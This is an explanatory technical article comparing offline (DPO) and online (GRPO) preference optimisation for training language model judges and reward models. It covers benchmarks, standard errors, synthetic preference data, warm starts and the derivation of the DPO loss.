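# Offline and online preference optimisation for training language model judges and reward models

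## Language model judges and the two ways of training them

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by language models. Developers use judges to score models on open-ended tasks, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward when they train another model. Any capable chat model can act as a judge if prompted to, but developers also train models specifically for the task. They usually train on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. In offline training, the judge learns from a fixed set of judgments collected beforehand, while in online training it generates new judgments during training and receives a rule-based reward for those that agree with the label.

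### One preference pair, three kinds of judge

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences between judges with a sorting problem. The task is to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. The correct answer is given as a bare list, "9.9, 9.11, 9.01". The wrong answer looks tidier because it is a full sentence, "The answer is 9.11, 9.9, 9.01".

A scalar reward model outputs one number for each answer and writes no reasoning. In the example the numbers are 4.8 and 4.7. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual construction in *RewardBench*. Developers give a language model a linear output layer that yields a single number *r*, then fit it to labelled pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, in which answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). A lead of 0.1 therefore gives the higher-scored answer only about a 52.5% chance of winning.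 A reader can't tell from the scores whether the arithmetic error affected them.

A pairwise judge reads both answers together and writes a trace, made up of its reasoning followed by a verdict. The reasoning can be poor. In the example, an ordinary generative judge picks the wrong answer, a sentence, crediting it with better formatting and accuracy. The judge trained by Huang and colleagues writes that the sentence is better formatted but incorrect, since 9.9 is larger than 9.11, and picks the bare list.

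A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time and ends its trace with a score. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prompts its pointwise judge to describe an ideal answer, compare the given answer with it, and assign a number from 0 to 10. On the sorting problem, such a judge might work out the correct order, find that the bare list matches it, and give 9.5. In a separate run, it might find 9.11 misplaced in the other answer and give 2.0. (Both scores are invented for illustration.) The judge's verdict is the answer with the higher score.

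Pairwise judges suffer from position bias, meaning their verdict can change when the two answers swap places. In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any training as a judge, picked the right answer for 67.4% of the pairs in one benchmark when they were shown in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders for only 32.3% of the pairs. This measure is called position-consistent accuracy, and a judge that guessed at random in each order would score 25%. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias, but it can give both answers the same score. The trained 8B pointwise judge tied on 8.0% of the same pairs.

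### What the label leaves out and what it can check

Huang and colleagues point out that preference data typically record which answer is better but not the reasoning that leads to that conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given texts, therefore has only the verdict to work with when training a generative judge. Prompting a model that has not been trained as a judge to reason first does not reliably solve this. In the *Think-J* experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.8 on a standard set of labelled pairs when it gave its verdict directly and 58.8 when it reasoned first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.4 and 77.5, respectively.

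The traces therefore have to come from somewhere else. A stronger model can write them, or the judge can write its own, with the labels used to separate good traces from bad. A few datasets offer more than a label. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) use as training data in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, includes an explanation of one or two sentences from a human annotator. This explanation gives the deciding reason for the preference but is much less detailed than a full trace.

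A label provides a check on the verdict. A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a few lines of code can compare it with the label and return 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. This is a rule-based reward, and it doesn't require anyone to grade the reasoning. It also works for matters of taste, such as which of two short stories is better, because the program only has to check whether the judge picked the story labelled as better. Whitehouse and colleagues used the same rule for 17,000 prompts from chat logs, typically open-ended, and for 5,000 mathematics problems. For their pointwise judge, the rule returns 1 if the better answer received the higher score. In September 2026, Hong and colleagues called reinforcement learning on a verdict-match reward the dominant way of training judges.

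The rule measures agreement with the label, so a verdict can satisfy it and still be wrong. People disagree about preferences, and Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older sets of human judgments at between 60% and 70%. A random guess between two verdicts also matches the label half the time, so some bad reasoning receives the full reward.

Hong and colleagues identify another weakness of the verdict reward, which matters most for subjective questions. The verdict on such questions depends on which criteria the judge applies and how it weighs them, and a single number at the end of the trace does not show where the judge chose the wrong criterion. Judges trained with annotators' explanations as a signal beat verdict-rewarded judges by 2 to 9 percentage points on categories such as chat and factuality. On mathematics and code, the verdict-rewarded judges performed about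 as well.

### Offline and online training

Both routes try to make traces that end in the right verdict more likely. The difference lies in where the traces come from.

For offline training, developers collect traces before training starts, use the labels to sort them into better and worse, and train the judge on this fixed collection. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the odds of a preferred trace over a rejected one. For online training, the current judge writes several traces, called rollouts, for each preference pair. The rule scores their verdicts, and the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), favours rollouts that score above the average for their prompt. The updated judge then writes new rollouts, so the training material changes along with the judge.

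In the sorting problem, an offline dataset might contain one trace that picks the bare list and another that picks the tidy sentence. DPO keeps pushing the probabilities of the two traces apart, even if the judge no longer favours tidy formatting. In online training, a judge that has solved the problem receives a reward of 1 on every rollout, so no rollout beats the average and the pair stops contributing to the reward signal. If the judge develops a new bias during training, such as a preference for whichever answer comes last, the bias appears in its rollouts and the rule can penalise it. A dataset collected earlier may contain no example of that bias. Online training takes more computation because the judge must generate text throughout. Developers can also take an intermediate approach and collect a new offline dataset after each round of training.

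### The reference model and KL divergence

A verdict reward depends on the end of the trace alone. The rest, around 500 tokens in the pairwise judges of Whitehouse and colleagues, is free to drift in any direction that does not hurt the verdict. To limit this, both routes commonly keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and hold the judge to it. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the judge has moved. For a prompt *x* and possible texts *y*, with π for the judge being trained and π_ref for the reference model, it is

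$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

Suppose the only possible texts are the verdicts A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the judge has not moved from the reference model, the divergence is zero. If training moves the judge to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. At 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The shift in probability is four times as large but the divergence is about eighteen times as large, so penalising the divergence discourages large changes far more than small ones. Exchanging the roles of the two models changes the divergence in the 0.9 and 0.1 case to 0.51.

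In real training, there are far too many possible traces to compute this sum exactly, so training programs estimate it from sampled traces. The two methods also apply the restraint differently. The GRPO objective that Huang and colleagues use multiplies the divergence by a constant and subtracts it from the rest of the objective. Their DPO loss has no separate divergence term. Instead, its constant multiplies the log-ratios between the judge and the reference model inside the loss. They write both constants as β, which is common but can be confusing because the two are not on the same scale. The names "DPO beta" and "KL loss coefficient" distinguish them.

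### Training a judge and training with a judge

Developers also use DPO and GRPO at a later stage, when they train another model with a finished judge. A judge in that role is a generative reward model. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses its judge as the source of reward in GRPO-style training of an instruction-following model. There, the rewarded texts are answers to users, and the reward comes from a fallible model. When developers train the judge itself, the rewarded texts are traces, and the reward comes from comparison with a label. A finding that GRPO beats DPO for a chat model, or the reverse, therefore may not carry over to judges. In what follows, the model in training is the judge.

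### Benchmarks and their margins of error

Researchers measure judges on labelled answers kept out of training. Five benchmarks recur in the literature:

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), combines about 10,200 pairs labelled by human voters with about 12,700 pairs that have a checkable right answer.
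- RM-Bench, from *RM-Bench* (2024), has about 4,000 samples and tests whether a judge catches small differences in content and resists a polished style.
- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one subtly wrong, and a judge must choose correctly in both orders.
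- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts. Outside one special category each comes with four answers, only one of them right, so guessing yields 25%.

The best judges now have little room to improve on RewardBench. A 70B judge in *J1*, built on a 2024 model, reached 93.3. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 90.3 on RewardBench and 75.8 on RewardBench 2, excluding the latter's special category. RewardBench can still separate small judges, so its results remain useful for 8B models.

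Scores on RM-Bench are also approaching the maximum. Its creators reported in 2024 that leading reward models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. By June 2026, in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.8 without any training as a judge, and the best entry scored 92.8. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in chat and code, where the best 30B judge of Hong and colleagues scored about 80, compared with about 95 in mathematics and safety.

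JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 distinguished between judges better in mid-2026. Chen and colleagues list top scores of 85.2 on JudgeBench and 85.0 on RewardBench 2 under the default protocols. A system with evaluation criteria tailored to individual samples reached 93.1 on JudgeBench, so the room for improvement on that benchmark depends on how much help the judge gets. The hardest category in RewardBench 2 is precise instruction following, such as answering without using a certain letter. The best judge that Hong and colleagues trained got 49% of these prompts right.

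The two halves of PPE are best read separately. In the 2025 tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.5 on the half with checkable answers, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. It scored 68.0 on the half based on human votes, which may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, given how often people disagree.

Small benchmarks also carry a lot of sampling noise. If a judge has accuracy *p* on *n* pairs, the standard error of that accuracy is

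$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 8B pairwise judge in *J1* scored 42.0% on JudgeBench. With 350 pairs, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 350) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 37% to 47%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty for wrong verdicts, which scored 44.9%. The 2.9-point gap is weak evidence that the penalty helped. For the 42 coding pairs alone, the standard error at the same accuracy would be 7.6 points.

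The standard error is much smaller on the larger sets. For the same judge, it is about 0.6 points on RewardBench and 0.4 on the checkable half of PPE. Two judges tested on the same pairs usually make some of the same errors, so counting the pairs on which they disagree gives a more precise comparison than two separate standard errors. The formula also treats the judge as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Measuring that variation requires more than one run, however large the benchmark is.

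## Preparing preference pairs and a starting model

Offline and online training both start from a set of preference pairs and a model that can write a usable trace. A judge can learn the errors in its labels under either method.

### Human labels

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and Anthropic's HH-RLHF are two public human preference datasets commonly used to train judges. Huang and colleagues trained judges on each and tested them on RewardBench. Their Llama-3-8B judge scored 84.1 with HelpSteer2-Preference and 81.1 with HH-RLHF, while their Qwen2.5-7B judge scored 85.3 and 82.0. Both models therefore scored about three points higher with HelpSteer2-Preference.

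Human preference labels can also reflect choices that no annotator made, such as how to weight different qualities. In HelpSteer2, the dataset that HelpSteer2-Preference extends, each answer has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) converts these ratings into preferences using recommended weights of 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4, respectively. Under these weights, an answer that is one point more correct and two points more verbose than its rival, but otherwise rated the same, gets the same score, since 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. A judge trained on the resulting labels learns this trade-off between correctness and verbosity.

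Human labels are expensive, especially for code and mathematics, which need expert annotators. Wang and colleagues add that the labels go out of date, because they describe the answers of older, weaker models.

### The synthetic recipe

Wang and colleagues avoid human labels by producing a worse answer on purpose. They start with a prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and proceed as follows:

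1. A language model answers the prompt normally. This becomes the better answer.
2. The model writes an altered prompt that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original.
3. The model writes a good answer to the altered prompt. This becomes the worse answer to the original prompt.

Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian dinners for a family of four. The altered prompt might ask for a week of vegetarian lunches for one office worker. The answer to that prompt would be fluent and well organised, but it would not give the user what they asked for. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer. Judges trained on those pairs scored lower on RewardBench (80.7, compared with 83.8 for the altered-prompt method), perhaps because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot.

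*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused these WildChat answers to train a judge called EvalPlanner and added problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Mixtral 8x22B wrote several solutions to each problem, and a solution with the correct final answer was preferred to one with an incorrect final answer. The collection has 17,588 WildChat pairs and 4,141 MATH pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on the same data, which they round to 17,000 and 5,000, to compare online training with EvalPlanner's DPO.

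A much smaller set may be enough for one round of training. Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with one round of DPO, and it scored 92.3 on RewardBench when trained on 5,000 pairs and 92.5 when trained on all 22,000. The standard error at that accuracy is about 0.5 points, so the other 17,000 pairs made no detectable difference.

Synthetic pairs performed about as well as human ones in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. After one round of SFT, a Llama-3-70B judge scored 85.6 with HelpSteer2 labels and 83.9 with synthetic labels. After four rounds, the scores were 87.0 and 87.7. The best of five mixtures reached 85.8 after one round, almost the same as HelpSteer2 alone.

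### What synthetic labels can teach wrongly

The label on a WildChat pair is assumed from how the answers were generated, so it can be wrong. The supposedly worse answer may be just as good if the altered prompt is too close to the original, and the supposedly better answer may be bad if the model misunderstands the original prompt.

A judge can learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct. The worse answer usually addresses a different request, so the judge can identify it by checking relevance alone and gets little practice comparing relevant answers that differ in accuracy or depth. The two answers also come from different prompt templates, and the model is given the better answer before it writes the worse one. Any resulting difference in length or phrasing could reveal which answer is worse. A quick check is to predict the labels from answer length alone. If the predictions are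 right much more than half the time, the judge can learn to rely on length too.

MATH pairs avoid the template problem because both solutions come from the same model and the same kind of prompt. But the label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as better than a careful solution with a slip in its last line.

The type of prompt matters too. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on pairs from four sources and measured the effect on RewardBench:

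| Source of pairs | Overall | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| WildChat, coding | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| WildChat, reasoning | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

Harmlessness data improved safety judgments by almost 18 points, but only the WildChat reasoning prompts improved performance on harder chat. A general-purpose judge therefore needs pairs from each kind of task it will evaluate, which is a good reason to combine WildChat with MATH.

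### Presenting each pair in both orders

A pairwise judge can also learn from the position of the better answer. If the better answer comes first in 60% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer is right on 60% of them. Wang and colleagues prevented this by randomising the order and then sampling the same number of examples for each verdict.

If the judge sees every pair in both orders, always picking the first answer is right exactly half the time, and each pair tests whether the judge can recognise the better answer in either position. For offline training, Saha and colleagues had the judge write 20 traces per pair in each order, with four attempts at each of five evaluation plans. They then matched right and wrong traces within the same order. For online training, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders in the same batch, which also lets them reward the judge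 only when it gets both right. Training on both orders instead of one random order per pair raised the 8B judge's position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 36.6% to 42.0%, but the gain on the checkable half of PPE was only 0.8 points.

When developers set aside validation data, they should keep both orderings of a pair in the same split. Otherwise, they will validate the judge on answers it was trained on. Pointwise judges score one answer at a time, so they don't need a second ordering.

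### Filtering for accuracy, difficulty and diversity

Huang and colleagues built a small dataset for the warm start, a short stage of SFT before the main training. They began with 10,000 pairs from Skywork-Preference-v0.2, a collection with carefully validated labels, and kept the 1,496 that a judge model got wrong at least once in three attempts. To increase diversity, they converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed prompts that were too similar to others. This left 870 pairs, and a final filter for accuracy left 707. They call the result LIMJ707.

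If the judge is right about a pair with probability *q* on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the difficulty filter keeps the pair with probability 1 − *q*³. A pair that the judge gets right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of being kept, and one that it gets right half the time has an 88% chance.

A mislabelled pair is even more likely to pass the filter, because a good judge will keep disagreeing with the wrong label. If 2% of the original 10,000 labels were wrong and the judge disagreed with all 200, those pairs would make up 13% of the 1,496 pairs that remain. The difficulty filter can therefore increase the share of wrong labels, so it is especially important to check label accuracy afterwards.

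*LongZero* (2026), which concerns questions about long documents, reports that questions the model always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same attribute. Its filter keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. This suits GRPO, which learns only from groups of rollouts with mixed rewards. The selection also depends on the model. The filter kept 13.1% of Qwen3-8B's own questions and 17.7% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's, so developers who change the starting model should run it again.

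Whether to keep pairs that the judge always gets wrong depends on which model writes the reasoning traces. Huang and colleagues could use these pairs for the warm start because a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the traces. Wang and colleagues relied on the judge's own traces, so they discarded any pair for which none of 15 attempts reached the labelled verdict. Saha and colleagues also dropped pairs without a correct trace. Discarding such pairs removes many bad labels, but also the hardest correctly labelled examples.

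The source of the pairs appears to matter more than their difficulty. Huang and colleagues warm-started Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different sets of 1,000 examples. The untrained model scored 68.8 on RewardBench. It scored 68.3 after training on a random sample from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, and 75.4 after training on a random sample of Skywork pairs. Using Skywork pairs that Llama-3 had failed raised the score to 76.1, a gain of only 0.7 points over the random Skywork sample, or about one standard error. Choosing the examples with the longest traces lowered the score to 74.2. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to a concentration of code and mathematics.

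### Deciding on a warm start

A warm start teaches the model to reason about two answers and finish with a verdict in the required format. Developers normally freeze the reference model after this stage, so the warm start also sets the baseline for measuring later drift.

The traces can come from a stronger model or from the model itself. Saha and colleagues used one of the model's own correct traces for each pair. In a test with 2,500 MATH prompts, training on these traces raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.8, only slightly above the 86.2 from training on verdicts alone. DPO then raised the score to 90.5. Whitehouse and colleagues began online training directly from Llama's instruction-tuned models.

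Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write traces for their 707 pairs. R1 first reasons at length and then briefly explains its decision. In one example, the task is to summarise a text about an aspiring professional photographer in three words, and the answers are "Find creative photos" and "Pictures capture moments". R1 compares the two answers repeatedly before choosing the one that mentions creativity. Huang and colleagues deleted the long deliberation and trained on the explanation and verdict, because they reasoned that one key factor is enough to decide most comparisons.

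They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer2-Preference by both routes, with these RewardBench scores:

| Warm start | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| Shortened traces | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Unshortened traces | 81.4 | 78.7 |

Shortened traces improved the result by 4.1 points offline and 3.3 online. Unshortened traces still helped offline training, but online training scored 2.1 points lower with them than with no warm start. Huang and colleagues report the scores for unshortened traces only in their preprint. The AAAI-26 version describes the shortening as a way to reduce training overhead.

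The limit on response length may explain the reversal. Online training allowed 3,072 tokens per response, and a trace that reaches the limit before its verdict loses the accuracy reward and is penalised for bad format. In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues plotted, responses grew longer during training, so a judge that started with long traces would have had less room to grow. Their paper does not report how many responses hit the limit, which would test this explanation most directly.

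Long traces may also make the online reward less informative. GRPO rewards or penalises a whole trace according to its outcome, so a longer trace contains more text that had no bearing on the verdict. The offline loss that Huang and colleagues used includes an SFT term that trains the judge to imitate the preferred trace token by token, which might have made offline training less sensitive to long traces. Their view that most comparisons depend on one key factor explains why shortening traces would help both offline and online training, but not why it would help online training so much more.

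The reversal could also be partly due to chance. If RewardBench is treated as 2,985 independent pairs, the difference between two scores near 80 has a standard error of about one point. Online training's 0.9-point lead with shortened traces is therefore too small to show that it was better. Offline training's 2.7-point lead with unshortened traces and the 5.4-point drop in online training when traces were left unshortened are harder to attribute to the choice of test pairs. But each score appears to come from a single training run, so the table is good evidence that these particular online judges differed and weaker evidence that long traces generally harm online training.

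Recent work on related tasks also gives mixed results for warm starts. In tests of *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a system for answering questions about videos, GRPO alone scored 66.1 on one benchmark, while SFT on reasoning traces followed by GRPO scored 61.7. GRPO alone also scored higher on two other benchmarks. The paper attributes the lower scores to low-quality traces that distorted a strong starting model.

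Two classification systems needed the extra stage. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) describes a model that reasons about how well a post matches a search query, a task close to judging. Without a warm start, the model often failed to follow its multi-step instructions. The developers fixed this with SFT on traces from stronger models, keeping only those that ended in the correct label. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which covers hateful and propagandistic memes, reports that GRPO had limited benefits when the model had to learn the output format and the classification task together.

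These results suggest testing the starting model before deciding whether to warm-start it with SFT. If it often leaves out the verdict or doesn't follow the instructions, a short warm start on filtered traces is likely to help. If it already writes sound traces in the right format, SFT could make it worse, so developers should compare it with a run that skips the warm start. This matters particularly for newer models such as Qwen3, which already reason before answering. Huang and colleagues did not test their method on such models and list this as a limitation.

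## Offline training with direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023 to train chat models on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Judge developers apply the same loss to traces. The prompt *x* contains the user's request and both answers. The preferred trace, *y_w*, ends in the labelled verdict, and the rejected trace, *y_l*, ends in the wrong one.

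### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from a reinforcement learning problem in which every trace has a reward *r(x, y)*. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here β is the DPO beta. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the judge's own traces, so both terms fit under one average:

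$$E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\, E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because it does not generally add up to 1 over all traces. Dividing it by its total, *Z(x)*, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

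The objective now equals β ln *Z(x)* − β D_KL(π ‖ π\*). Training cannot change *Z(x)*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same closed-form optimum, which shifts the reference model's probabilities towards traces with higher rewards. For example, if there are only two traces, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, then with β = 1 the best judge gives the first trace a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

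Nobody can compute *Z(x)* for a real judge, because it sums over every possible trace. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

The reward is now β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one trace beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the *Z(x)* terms cancel. Replacing π\* with the judge in training, π, gives the DPO loss for one pair of traces:

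$$L_{DPO} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The quantity in the large brackets is the margin. Computing it requires only the probabilities of two existing traces under two models, so the judge does not have to generate text during training.

### A worked example

Natural logarithms of probabilities have the nat as their unit. A rise of 2 nats multiplies a probability by e², about 7.4, and a fall of 3 nats divides it by e³, about 20. Suppose DPO beta is 0.1 and training has moved the preferred trace up 2 nats and the rejected trace down 3, both relative to the reference model. Then:

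- the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5
- the preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62
- the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47

Before DPO, the judge and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

The figure of 0.62 is the modelled probability that the preferred trace beats the rejected one, based on how much each one's probability has changed from the reference model, and not the judge's accuracy. If the judge was originally 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected trace than the preferred one, a relative shift of 5 nats reduces that ratio by a factor of 148, so the judge is still almost seven times more likely to write the rejected one.

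For each nat of change in either trace's log-probability, the loss changes at a rate of β(1 − *p*), where *p* is the preference probability. In the example, the rate falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.038. Trace pairs that the judge already separates well therefore have less influence, but the rate never reaches zero. Since the verdict rule always prefers the correct trace, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so developers need another criterion for when to stop training. Saha and colleagues chose their final model by testing saved versions on held-out pairs. β also affects how far training moves the judge.

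### Sampling traces and sorting them by verdict

Three groups published DPO-trained judges in September and October 2024. Because preference data rarely include traces, the groups had to generate their own. The most direct way is to have the judge evaluate each preference pair several times and sort the traces by verdict.

Mahan and colleagues built on the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), an earlier method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. They compared a STaR-SFT judge, which imitates only correct reasoning traces, with a STaR-DPO judge, which learns from correct and incorrect ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, made a similar comparison with a judge called Con-J, using human-labelled pairs in creative writing, mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference.

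| Model and test set | Starting point | SFT on correct traces | DPO on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback (Mahan and colleagues) | 67.8 | 67.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, creative writing (Ye and colleagues) | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics (Ye and colleagues) | 63.4 | 64.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, code (Ye and colleagues) | 61.7 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, RewardBench (Huang and colleagues) | 76.5 | 74.8 | 83.2 |
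| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench (Huang and colleagues) | 80.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The last two rows start from the model after its warm start on 707 traces. In all six rows, SFT changed accuracy by less than two points, while DPO improved it by 3 to 22 points. This agreement is more convincing than any single row because the three groups used different models, data and ways of making traces.

Ye and colleagues suggest an explanation. SFT can lower its loss by teaching the judge the wording that correct traces share, without teaching it to find the errors. For example, one correct trace might say that answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better, while the correct trace for another preference pair might say the reverse in mostly the same words. In DPO, phrases that appear in both the preferred and the rejected trace largely cancel out, which leaves the parts that differ.

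STaR-DPO also did well on data unlike its training set. After training on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 general instruction-following pairs, it scored 81.9 on RewardBench, compared with 77.8 for the untrained model. But both scores come from a majority vote over 32 traces, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. With a single trace, STaR-DPO would therefore score about 78, close to the 78.9 of a judge trained to give its verdict without reasoning.

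The benefit of reasoning was clearer after training on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. STaR-DPO scored 87.2 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, while the judge without reasoning scored 70.8 and a scalar reward model did worse than chance. Training on this narrower dataset lowered performance on the rest of RewardBench, where STaR-DPO scored 75.0, three points below the untrained judge.

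Sampling produces fewer trace pairs as the judge becomes more consistent. If the judge is right with probability *q* on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts include both a correct and an incorrect trace is

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

Ye and colleagues used eight attempts, which makes this probability 57% when *q* is 0.9 and 15% when *q* is 0.98. Preference pairs that the judge always gets wrong also provide no trace pairs.

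### Writing a trace for a given verdict

Developers can get both traces for any preference pair by giving the model each verdict in turn and having it write the supporting reasoning. Ye and colleagues prompt the model twice, hinting once that the better answer is better and once that the worse answer is. They then remove the hints and train the judge as if it had written both traces in response to the ordinary prompt.

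Without the hinted traces, accuracy fell from 72.4 to 61.3 in creative writing and from 85.0 to 77.4 in mathematics. The fall in code, from 70.1 to 68.2, was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may come from the additional data, since removing the hinted traces also leaves some preference pairs with no trace pair.

Huang and colleagues divide the work between two models, a judge and a critic, which they warm-start on the same 707 examples. Unlike the judge, the critic receives a verdict along with the answers and writes reasoning to support it. For each preference pair:

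1. The judge writes a trace.
2. If its verdict is correct, the critic receives the wrong verdict and writes the rejected trace.
3. If its verdict is wrong, the critic receives the correct verdict and writes the preferred trace.

In the sorting problem from the introduction, if the judge correctly picks the bare list, its trace becomes the preferred one. The critic then has to argue for the tidy but incorrect sentence, perhaps by praising its format. DPO trains the judge to favour the arithmetic over the argument about formatting.

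The *Think-J* preprint compares this method with sampling. Llama-3-8B scored 81.2 on RewardBench with sampled pairs and 83.2 with critic-written pairs, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.7 and 83.3 respectively. The standard error is about one point, so neither gain is conclusive alone, but both models improved. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning category, where Llama gained 7.1 points and Qwen 4.3.

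In the Llama comparison, the category scores reported for critic-written pairs match those from the third of three training rounds, and the paper does not report how many rounds the sampling version had. Extra rounds probably do not explain the difference, since the first round with critic-written pairs also scored 83.2 overall.

Using two models may also give the judge a shortcut. If the judge is right on 80% of the preference pairs, the critic writes the rejected trace in 80% of the trace pairs. DPO can then reduce its loss by making the judge avoid the critic's style. Warm-starting both models on the same traces should limit this problem by making their styles similar. Ye and colleagues avoid it in their hinted pairs because the same model writes both traces with a hint.

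The risk is greater in *FairJudge* (2026), where a stronger teacher judge writes the preferred trace and the current judge or a weaker one writes the rejected trace. Any consistent difference in style between the two models then identifies the preferred trace, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. But the teacher may also supply arguments that the judge would rarely produce.

Mahan and colleagues found that judges trained on reasoning traces written for a known verdict can generalise poorly. They gave a model the correct label, had it write supporting reasoning, and trained a judge on the result with SFT. The judge matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs from both training sets but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. They suggest that the traces differed too much from what the judge would write itself, so it learned to reproduce them only on familiar data. GPT-4's traces caused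 a similar problem: a judge trained only on them scored 70.5 on RewardBench, while one trained on them in the first round and on its own traces afterwards scored 78.3.

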